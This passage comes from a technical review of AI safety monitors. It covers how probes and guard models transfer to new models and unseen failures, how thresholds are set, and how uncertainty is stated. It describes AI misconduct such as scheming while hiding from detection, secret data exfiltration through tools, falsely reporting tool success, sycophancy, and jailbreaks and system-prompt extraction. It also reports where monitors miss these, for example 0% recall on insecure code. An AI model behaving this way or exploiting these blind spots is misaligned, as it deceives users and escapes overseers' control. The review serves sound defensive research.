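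*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos( *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) ).

With 300 anchors, every model describes a text with 300 numbers in the same order, so one probe can read them all.

Alpman and Altun instead run 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, find the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations, and apply it to the probe. They measure how much of the probe's advantage over chance survives the move:

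retention = (AUROC after mapping − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the new model − 0.5).

Across 12 pairs of models, probes mapped from one model to the other kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three tasks where the label depends only on the prompt. They kept less on sycophancy, where the label also depends on how the model behaves. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes (about 38% retained) and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simpler probes (75% retained). The models often behaved differently on the same prompt, and even a perfectly mapped probe would still predict the old model's behaviour. These differences in behaviour explained nearly all of the simpler probes' loss on prompts where the user's opinion opposed the correct answer.

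In their leave-one-family-out test, Alpman and Altun averaged the mapped probes from all the other families. The average beat a typical single probe by 0.004 to 0.018 AUROC. Most of the gain came from adding the second family, and little came from the third.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) developed quotient transfer, a method for moving probes from one model to another. They start with 11 probes and discard every direction in activation space that affects none of the probes' scores. They then use unlabelled texts to map what remains into the new model. The table gives the AUROC of three probes they moved from Qwen-2.5-7B.

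| Probe for | Qwen-2.5-7B itself | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |

The sentiment probe lost almost no performance in Mistral, while the jailbreak probe lost most of its advantage over chance. A good result for one probe is therefore weak evidence that another will transfer well, even with the same pair of models and the same map. Only Mistral is from another family, so the table can't show how much results vary between unfamiliar families.

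Bakker and Louizos developed probes that predict whether a guard model would label the monitored model's answer unsafe. Their pool contained three Qwen models, two Llamas and a Mistral. They first left out one model at a time, but this usually left a relative in the pool, so it was not a family holdout. They then tested three models, each from a different family outside the pool.

| Source of the prompts | Left-out model from the pool (mean AUROC) | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
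|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

Five of the six results for outside families are lower than the mean for left-out models from the pool, but the lack of related models in the pool may not be the only reason. On BeaverTails, the outside models gave unsafe answers only 1.0% to 4.8% of the time, which would be about two to ten answers in a test set of 200. The BeaverTails estimates for Gemma and GPT-OSS are very uncertain.

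### Detecting misalignment and controlling it

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. This is called emergent misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) by fine-tuning them on the same insecure code. For each model, Syed ran 115 prompts through the original and fine-tuned versions and took the difference between their average activations as the misalignment direction.

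This direction separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four families. Syed computed the direction separately in each family, so no probe was tested on an unfamiliar model. Syed also used the same 115 prompts to find the direction and to test it. The labels record only which version produced the activations, and just 37% to 66% of the fine-tuned models' answers contained unrequested code, Syed's measure of misbehaviour. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show that the probe could pick out the bad answers.

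As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and got an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0. Fine-tuning normally changes activations at least slightly, so an effect of zero is surprising, and the control would be worth repeating.

Syed also mapped each direction into the other three models. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 93% across the 12 pairs, where 50% is chance. Some of these figures are very uncertain. The 93% accuracy from Llama to Gemma has a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 97%. The Gemma to Ministral figure is much more precise, at 90% with an interval of 84% to 93%.

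To test whether the directions could control behaviour, Syed then subtracted them from the fine-tuned models' activations as the models ran. Within a model, this reduced the number of answers with unrequested code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same size had much less effect in three of the four families. In the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed used.

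Mapped directions reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs. But in each of those six, a control direction, such as a random one, had at least half as much effect. The mapped directions may therefore have worked mostly by disturbing the model rather than by removing misalignment.

The directions that were better at detection were not always better at control either. The direction mapped from Ministral to Qwen was 85% accurate but prevented only one answer with unrequested code, while the direction mapped from Qwen to Llama was 77% accurate and prevented 46. A successful steering experiment is therefore poor evidence that a mapped probe will work as a monitor, and a failed one doesn't rule it out.

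Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that classifiers trained on one misaligned model's activations worked well on other misaligned models. However, all these models were versions of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data, such as risky financial advice. The result therefore shows that the classifiers can transfer to models with unfamiliar training data, but it doesn't test whether they transfer to another model family.

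### A rival's current model or the developer's next one

A monitor can do better on a model of the same age from a developer it has never seen than on the next generation from a developer it was trained on, so a family holdout is not always the hardest test. In Nakajima and Mizuno's comparison of model versions, a text detector trained on GPT-4o caught nearly all the rewrites by Llama 3.3, while one trained on GPT-4 caught almost none of those by GPT-5.4, a failure that holding out Llama 3.3 would not have revealed.

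Adding more families to the training data did not help detectors catch GPT-5's rewrites. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions, from three vendors, caught 26.7% of them, and one trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions caught 26.6%. Models of the same period may write alike because their developers use similar data and methods, or train on each other's outputs.

Nobody has shown which test is harder for activation probes. Lee and Kondor's jailbreak probe did better on other Qwen models than on Mistral, but those Qwen models were all from the 2.5 generation.

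A probe can become less accurate even within a model family. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept probes fixed while updating the two models they monitored. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused a drop that large in only 1% to 3% of tests.

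When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information was still there but the old probes no longer read it correctly. A new generation usually changes a model more than light fine-tuning does. A fair comparison would test one frozen probe on both a rival's model of the same age and the developer's next-generation model.

### Holding out a family and everything later

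To estimate how a monitor would do on a future model from an unfamiliar developer, the tester has to hold out both the family and the later period. For a family *g* and a cut-off date *t*, the two sets of model versions are

training = { versions outside *g*, released before *t* }

test = { versions in *g*, released on or after *t* }.

The tester has to follow the same rule when choosing settings, and can't use the missing family *g*. For a cut-off in January 2026, the tester could train candidate monitors on versions released before July 2025, leaving out one of the remaining families, and compare them on that family's releases from the second half of 2025.

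Testing the same monitor on the combinations this rule leaves out helps explain a low score. The recall figures below are invented.

| | Released before the cut-off | Released after the cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Families in the training data | 95% | 60% |
| Family left out | 88% | 45% |

In this example, an unfamiliar family lowers the monitor's score by 7 points, a later release lowers it by 35, and both together lower it by 50. A company that plans to stay with its supplier should use the 60% figure, and one that may switch to a new developer's future model should use the 45% figure. An ordinary family holdout that ignored dates could have given a score close to 88%.

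The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same tasks and the top-left figure comes from cases the monitor was not trained on. The tester also has to check how the later releases were made, because a new model from the left-out family may be distilled from one in the training data. With five families and three cut-off dates, there are at most 15 combined tests, and fewer if some families released nothing after a cut-off.

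## Open-set tests with unfamiliar failures and attacks

A monitor that works on every new model may still miss kinds of misconduct that were absent from its training data. An open-set test measures this by withholding whole kinds of failure or attack from training. The idea comes from computer vision. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) that almost all experiments used closed sets, in which every class in the test also appears in training. A closed-set classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to label a horse as one or the other. In open-set recognition, the classifier must also reject inputs from classes it was not trained on.

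*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, distinguishes known classes, each with its own labelled examples, from "known unknown" classes, which are labelled negative examples that need not form meaningful groups. In a monitor's training data, familiar kinds of misconduct are known classes, and the mixture of harmless conversations is a known unknown class. A new kind of misconduct belongs to neither, but the monitor labels it anyway, because a classifier assigns a label to every possible input, even one far from any training example. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, defines open space risk as the portion of the input space that a classifier labels as known although it lies far from the known training data.

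### Why "unsafe" is not a single class

A safety monitor has only two labels, but it can still encounter unfamiliar classes of behaviour because "unsafe" covers behaviours with little in common, such as explaining how to build a weapon and lying about a failed file upload. Training a monitor on examples of the first doesn't teach it to recognise the second. The dangerous part of open space is the region the monitor labels safe, because unsafe behaviour there goes undetected.

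*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-set methods, points out that an unknown input need not look uncertain to the classifier. Suppose a monitor has learned to add up signs of dangerous content into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>) that a message is unsafe. A cheerful message that falsely reports a successful upload contains no dangerous content, so it might score −6. The monitor would then give it a 0.25% chance of being unsafe, even if it resembled no training conversation. A system that passes only uncertain cases to a stronger model would not pass this one on.

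### A benchmark with seven withheld failures

Ready-made guard models are hard to test this way because their developers have trained them on so many kinds of failure that a tester would struggle to find a new one. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of requests to an assistant. A language model wrote answers with different levels of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful the answers really were.

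The test sets contain seven kinds of failure that are not in the training data. The table gives the recall of a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, which caught 90.8% of familiar failures.

| Withheld failure | What happens | Recall |
|---|---|---:|
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user into harmful actions | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | It flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
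| Jailbreaks | It answers a harmful request disguised by, for example, a cipher | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Its reasoning describes a hidden harmful goal and how to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool use | It secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | It claims that a failed or impossible tool call succeeded | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | It writes code with a security hole | 0.0% |

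Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but that includes the familiar failures. The average for the seven withheld failures is 31.3%. The main result is that the guard model caught a fair share of four withheld failures and almost none of the other three. Larger models did no better on the worst case, insecure code. All six guard models in the study, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, caught 0.0% of it.

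Each threshold flags 1% (about 22) of 2,160 safe conversations similar to the training data, so the 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar kinds of safe conversation.

Feng and colleagues checked for leaks by having a language model search samples of the data for the defining property of each withheld failure. The model found the property in 93% to 100% of the matching test conversations. In the guard model's training data, it found each of six of the seven properties in less than 3% of conversations, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. It found the seventh, controlling behaviour, in 7.8% of the training conversations. The guard model also caught this withheld failure most often, so the failure may not have been entirely new to it.

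The controlling, sycophancy and scheming tests also use prompts from the same source as the training data, many of them about violence or other harmful subjects. The guard model may have caught some of these conversations because of their subject rather than by recognising the new failure. It could not rely on subject matter in this way in the tests with code and tool calls.

### Detecting unfamiliar conversations

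A novelty detector estimates how much a conversation differs from the training data. It can flag a conversation that contains a failure or attack without needing examples of that failure or attack, but it will also flag harmless conversations that are unusual.

One method uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*th of *n* tokens a probability of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the usual formula is

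perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ].

Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict the safe training conversations, so high perplexity suggests that a conversation is unlike those conversations. This works best when many tokens are unusual, as in a long flattering answer. A lie about a tool call may contain only a few unusual tokens, which have little effect on perplexity. For example, if a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering the probability of ten of those tokens to 0.02 raises the perplexity only to 2.07.

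The second method uses the guard model's activations. Let *a* be the activation vector for a conversation, taken from the last layer at the last token. Let *μ* be the average of these vectors over the safe training conversations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance is

*d*(*a*) = √[ (*a* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*a* − *μ*) ].

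This measures distance relative to normal variation. A shift of 3 units counts as a distance of 1 in a direction where safe conversations have a standard deviation of 3, and as 6 where their standard deviation is 0.5.

The detector can only pick up differences that the guard model represents. Training to separate safe from unsafe conversations may leave the last layer with little information about anything else, such as whether a tool call returned an error. In a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and the sycophantic and controlling ones lay along it too.

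To combine the two kinds of monitor, Feng and colleagues used

*S* = *S*<sub>guard</sub> + *λ* *S*<sub>novelty</sub>.

They chose the largest *λ* that did not lower recall on familiar failures, so they did not use the withheld failures to choose it. The table below shows results for Gemma 2 9B, and its third column is the mean over the seven withheld failures.

| System | Recall on familiar failures | Recall on withheld failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
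|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guard model alone | 90.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Using both detectors raised the paper's own average, which includes familiar failures, from 38.8% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. Recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming, but only from 0.0% to 0.6% on insecure code. It fell slightly on hidden tool use. Using the guard model alone but accepting a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1% would have helped almost as much, raising the average to 44.1%.

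The gain also varied with the underlying model. Among guard models built on Qwen2.5, one with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors slightly outperformed one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors (29.9% against 28.5% on withheld failures). But on Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

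The last column of the table shows that the system raised many false alarms once it included Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, which are machine translations of safe test conversations. Suppose 2% of a company's harmless traffic is in Swahili and the system flags 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4%, or 2.95%, nearly three times the intended rate.

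Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering recall on the withheld failures. So a developer can quickly correct a known source of false alarms. But a new model or product may introduce many unfamiliar but harmless things at once, and someone has to notice each one and collect examples. The benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the correction makes the system miss failures in Swahili.

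### Whether varied training data is enough

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. With enough variety, a guard model might learn a general concept of misconduct that covers new kinds. But a withheld failure may also become easier to catch just because the training data now includes something similar. MOOD's two failures involving tools, for example, resemble each other.

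Feng and colleagues compared two approaches to separate these explanations. For each withheld failure, they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six failures added to its training data. The "union" recall is the share of cases that at least one of the six models flags. They also trained a single "all-but-one" guard model with all six failures added. Both approaches benefit when an added failure resembles the withheld one, so if the single model does clearly better, it has probably learned something from the variety itself.

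| Withheld failure (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Varied data clearly helped detect scheming, where the all-but-one model beat the union for all six underlying models. The results for hidden tool use were less consistent, and with Qwen2.5-32B the all-but-one model caught only 0.5% of cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

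The comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-but-one model because false alarms add up in a union, as they did with the 23 separate text detectors. Here they reach as much as 6% of familiar safe conversations. A single threshold for the whole union would lower the union's recall and make the benefit of variety look larger.

Training on varied data also helped more than novelty detection. Mean recall on the failure left out of training was 51.8% for the all-but-one models, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. But this approach required labelled examples of six more failures, and the models still missed almost all insecure code, which resembles none of those failures.

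### From safety to written rules

Going from detecting harmful conversations to detecting broken regulations is a larger step. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested an activation probe on eleven datasets, seven about safety and four about compliance with legal or professional rules. The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.849 when it was calibrated on each test dataset's own training portion. When the researchers withheld that dataset but kept related ones, the mean was 0.728, the same as for a word-frequency classifier. When they withheld every dataset of the same type, as described earlier, the mean fell to about chance.

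The compliance average of 0.476 combines very different results. The probe trained only on safety data scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, a collection of cases about regulations and company policies, but 0.294 on professional rules in finance and 0.314 on those in law. The finance and law scores are far below 0.5, which means the probe usually ranked acceptable cases as worse than violations.

The probe may have learned how violations are usually described without learning to apply a rule. Each OmniCompliance case contains a rule and a description of what someone did. When the researchers deleted the rule and refitted the probe, its AUROC barely changed (0.952 with the rule, 0.955 without).

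To test this more directly, they wrote sets of two rules and two situations, in which each situation breaks one rule and complies with the other. In one set, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the two limits. The situations are a personal account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. A detector has to use both the rule and the situation to get all four combinations right.

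Existing probes and guard models scored close to chance on these sets, and the best probe retrained on them reached an AUROC of only 0.670. A prompted language model got all four combinations right in about 74% of 40 sampled sets when it could reason step by step, but in none when it had to answer with a single token.

A kind of violation can still be unfamiliar to a guard model after a company adds a rule against it to the model's instructions. Latent Policy Guard, a guard model that accepts written policies, flagged 182 of the violations in these sets. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that allowed the same action, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of those cases.

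### Four attacks that look alike to the detector

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which looks for attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. They trained its main classifier on three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, holding out each family in turn. Mean recall was 99.98%, with no false alarms. By contrast, the classifier in Akhi's study missed most of the obfuscated prompt injections withheld from its training.

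Of the four attack programs, one paraphrases requests repeatedly, one uses mathematical optimisation, one is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and one makes random changes to existing prompts. AdvGuard's main classifier, however, doesn't receive the wording of the queries. The system measures how similar each query is to earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one if the similarity is high enough. The classifier receives only the pattern and strength of these links.

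An attacker who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing cluster of linked queries, no matter which program writes them. Unrelated harmless questions mostly remain unlinked. The classifier may therefore receive nearly the same input from all four families, even if their text differs greatly.

A simple way to check is to train on one family at a time and test on each of the others. If training on any one family catches the other three, the four amount to a single kind of attack for this detector. The result is still useful because it suggests that AdvGuard would catch a fifth program that also works by rewording requests, but it gives little reason to expect the same recall on an attack without that pattern, such as one that succeeds with a single request or spreads its queries across many accounts. The classifier takes over only when a cluster reaches 30 queries. Until then, the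 system relies on a separate classifier that reads each prompt, which caught 69% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations on its own.

The harmless examples were not new either, since they came from the same pool of prompts in training and testing. Each test round had about 1,000 of them. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with real conversations from the WildChat dataset, where users often stay on one topic. AdvGuard had a false positive rate of 3.4% in that experiment.

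### Attacks that a pretrained model already knows

Withholding an attack from a monitor's training data removes it only from the data the tester controls. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied this with attacks on websites. In their setup, a fast model checks every web request and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more careful system. The researchers withheld one of seven attack families at a time and let the fast model pass on at most about 5% of harmless requests.

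One family was path traversal, in which an attacker uses sequences such as "../" to reach files outside the folder a website means to share. ModernBERT, a small pretrained text model fine-tuned for this task, flagged 99.8% of these attacks when its fine-tuning data included the family and 55.4% of the same attacks when it didn't. Repeating the training without the family ten times gave rates from 50% to 81%, so a single run could have been misleading. The model was also confident in many of its errors, rating between 37% and 60% of the withheld attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks.

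As in MOOD, a novelty detector helped a little. With one based on Mahalanobis distance added, the best of the ten runs detected path traversal 87% of the time, up from 81%. Its results for other families changed by at most 4 points.

Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, passed on at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. Kisielewicz and colleagues asked each model whether each request was an attack, without training it, and set the threshold from harmless requests alone. Withholding a family therefore didn't change any decision or make any attack new to these models. All seven families come from public lists, and some of the attacks have been famous for years. The developers haven't fully documented the models' training data, which may well contain the same attacks.

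This problem affects high scores more than low ones. A pretrained model may detect a withheld attack because it learned about that attack in pretraining, but earlier exposure can't explain a miss. Gemma 2's pretraining data almost certainly included text about insecure code, yet the guard model built on it missed every example of insecure code in MOOD. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what to count as unsafe mainly from later training, so withholding failures at that stage is still a meaningful test.

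A tester could instead use a model that is older than the attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. They used T0, a language model trained before the disclosure. But T0 usually ranked attacks from two familiar families below harmless requests (AUROC 0.19 and 0.23). It was too weak for a failure on Log4Shell to be informative, so the researchers dropped the test.

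They also tested attacks on 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. Jev passed on 98% of the attacks, but this may be partly because the requests looked unusual in other ways. For 62 attack requests, the researchers replaced the malicious part with an ordinary value, such as a search term, and kept everything else. Jev passed on all 62 attacks, but also 37% of the harmless copies.

The best evidence on new attacks comes from vulnerabilities published after a model's release. Jev flagged attacks on all nine vulnerabilities published after its release, and Clef flagged attacks on four of the five published after its own. With only nine cases, Jev's true recall on such attacks could be as low as 66% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The nine also belong to familiar classes of attack, so they don't test whether Jev would recognise a new class.

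## Setting the threshold and stating the uncertainty

A threshold that suits one model can fail on the next even if the monitor still ranks the cases well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for linear probes that flag harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

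The false positive rate rose most, from 1.0% to 15.1%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, although AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the probe flagged fewer prompts of both kinds. Its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shifting every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can change the share of harmless examples that a fixed threshold flags. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

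Shire and Kim also re-set the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model. This brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons where they report it. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, recall had risen from 39.6% to 79.1% under the old threshold because the monitor was flagging more prompts of every kind, and re-setting the threshold lowered recall to 35.1%.

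Even when the threshold is adjusted for each model, a monitor with a high AUROC can have poor recall, as the text detector Binoculars did. Across the updates that Duan tested, probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

### Setting the threshold before the new model arrives

"Recall at a 1% false positive rate" can describe two tests. In the first, the tester sets the threshold on earlier data and applies it to the held-out model, which measures what an installed monitor would have done. In the second, the tester picks the threshold from the held-out model's own labelled results, which nobody would have had on release day.

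*ArtifactBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated music, considers only thresholds that flag at most 5% of harmless calibration examples, chooses the one with the highest recall, and fixes it before testing. The tester should also report the false positive rate on the held-out model alongside the intended rate, a comparison that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls calibration transfer.

A monitor's actual false-alarm rate can differ from the intended rate even without a new model. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that read injected instructions, using different tasks for calibration and testing. Two monitors with thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Another had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases where the agent acted unsafely when its threshold was meant for a 5% false-alarm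 rate.

The threshold also has to match how false alarms are counted, whether per check or per task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times per task and each check has a 5% false positive rate, Gao calculates that 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm, assuming the checks are independent. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each task avoids this.

Calibration needs enough independent harmless tasks too. If the threshold is the highest score among *n* of them, the tester can be 95% sure that the false positive rate is at most α when

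*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

That takes 59 tasks for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 tasks, so the monitor had no valid threshold. Its false positive rate was zero only because it raised no alarms.

After a release, a team can reasonably set the threshold again using harmless cases from the new model, as long as the test includes that step and the time it takes. For a probe that reads prompts, the team can run old harmless prompts through the new model on release day. A monitor that reads transcripts needs new ones, and someone has to check that they are harmless.

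### A million transcripts

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts, 100 of which contain real misconduct, and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares a recall of 95% with a recall of 26.6%, which is what the text detectors achieved on GPT-5 in Nakajima and Mizuno's time split.

| | Recall of 95% | Recall of 26.6% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real cases caught | 95 | about 27 |
| Real cases missed | 5 | about 73 |
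| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alarms | 10,094 | about 10,026 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.94% | 0.27% |

The collapse in recall lowers the number of alarms by less than 1%. If false alarms are independent, their number has a standard deviation of about 100 per batch of a million, which is more than the drop of 68 alarms.

The last row follows from the formula for precision in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). If π is the share of transcripts with misconduct, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

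precision = π*R* / [π*R* + (1 − π)*F*].

Here π is 0.0001, so false alarms swamp the real cases at either recall.

Reviewers who check every alarm would see confirmed cases fall from 95 to 27, but they couldn't tell whether the monitor had got worse or the new model was behaving better. Checking a random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much, because it would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 73 missed cases. To measure recall directly, the team needs a set of transcripts with known misconduct by the new model.

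A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice. At the Mistral probe's 15.1% rate, the same million transcripts would produce about 151,000 false alarms.

### Counting models instead of transcripts

Ten thousand transcripts from one model can give a precise estimate of recall on that model. But for a claim about new models, the sample size is the number of held-out models, because a monitor's results on transcripts from the same model tend to be correlated.

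*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes for test questions that come in groups. If results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. If they are uncorrelated, every question counts separately. Most cases fall in between. For *K* models with *m* transcripts each, where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same model, a standard formula for the effective number of transcripts is

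*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *Km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With 20 models, 500 transcripts from each and a within-model correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 transcripts provide about as much information as 66 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many from the same models raises the equivalent number to only 67.

A simple way to state the uncertainty is to count the models the monitor failed on and give a confidence interval for the failure rate. In the time split by Nakajima and Mizuno, recall collapsed on two of 20 releases, and the count is the same wherever the cut-off for a collapse is set between 27% and 85% recall. The observed failure rate is 10%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. At a true rate of 1.2%, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more collapses in 20 releases, and at 31.7% there would be the same chance of two or fewer.

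The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −3% to 23%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that this method is among the least accurate, especially for small samples and rates near 0 or 1. The method also gives an interval of zero width when a test has no failures.

Suppose a monitor works on all five families in a leave-one-family-out test. If its true failure rate across families is *p*, the chance of passing all five is (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is 45%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is then 45%. By the same formula that gave the number of calibration tasks, ruling out a failure rate above 10% at this confidence level would take 29 families without a failure, far more than the four or five in most of the tests described above.

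Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are related. The 20 releases came from only three vendors, and successive detectors shared much of their training data. After GPT-5, every detector for a later OpenAI version had GPT-5's text in its training data, so those successes are weak evidence about the next big change in style. If the 20 releases were equivalent to only ten independent ones with one collapse, the interval would widen to between 0.3% and 45%. The calculation also assumes that future releases will resemble past ones, and an interval can't test that assumption.

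### Resampling whole models

An exact interval works for counts of failures. For an average, such as mean recall, the tester can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. The draws have to be of whole models:

1. From *K* held-out models, draw *K* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the transcripts of each model drawn and calculate the mean recall across those models.
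3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The rule in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is to resample "the cluster and never the row", because resampling individual rows makes the results look more certain than they are. If several versions are closely related, the tester should resample whole families. To compare two monitors, the tester should use the same resamples for both.

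Suppose a monitor's recall on five families is 95%, 94%, 93%, 90% and 27%, with 200 real cases from each. The mean is 79.8%. Resampling individual transcripts gives an interval of about 77% to 82%, while resampling whole families gives about 53% to 94%.

In a variation called the hierarchical bootstrap, the tester also redraws the transcripts within each model. In simulations of texts by different people, Anglin found this method more accurate when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had written only a few.

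Bootstrapping does not make five families a large sample. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) warns that its own narrow intervals, from five datasets, are not evidence of a large effective sample. A bootstrap also can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. If all five families had a recall above 90%, so would every family in every resample, but the exact bound would still allow up to 45% of families to fall short of that level.

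The error bars in Nakajima and Mizuno's time split show how much recall varied over ten random divisions of the papers. They indicate how the result might change with other abstracts, but not with other model versions.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use calibration data to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about future cases. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* to stop a model partway through an unsafe answer. A second model scores the answer's safety after each step, and the monitor stops the answer the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. Low scores mean danger, so raising λ causes more alarms.

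To limit false alarms to a rate ε, they run the monitor on *n* safe calibration answers. If *A*(λ) is the share of these that it would stop, they choose the largest λ for which

[*n* / (*n* + 1)] × *A*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra term in effect counts the next answer as one more false alarm. With 199 safe answers and a 5% limit, the threshold may stop at most nine of them.

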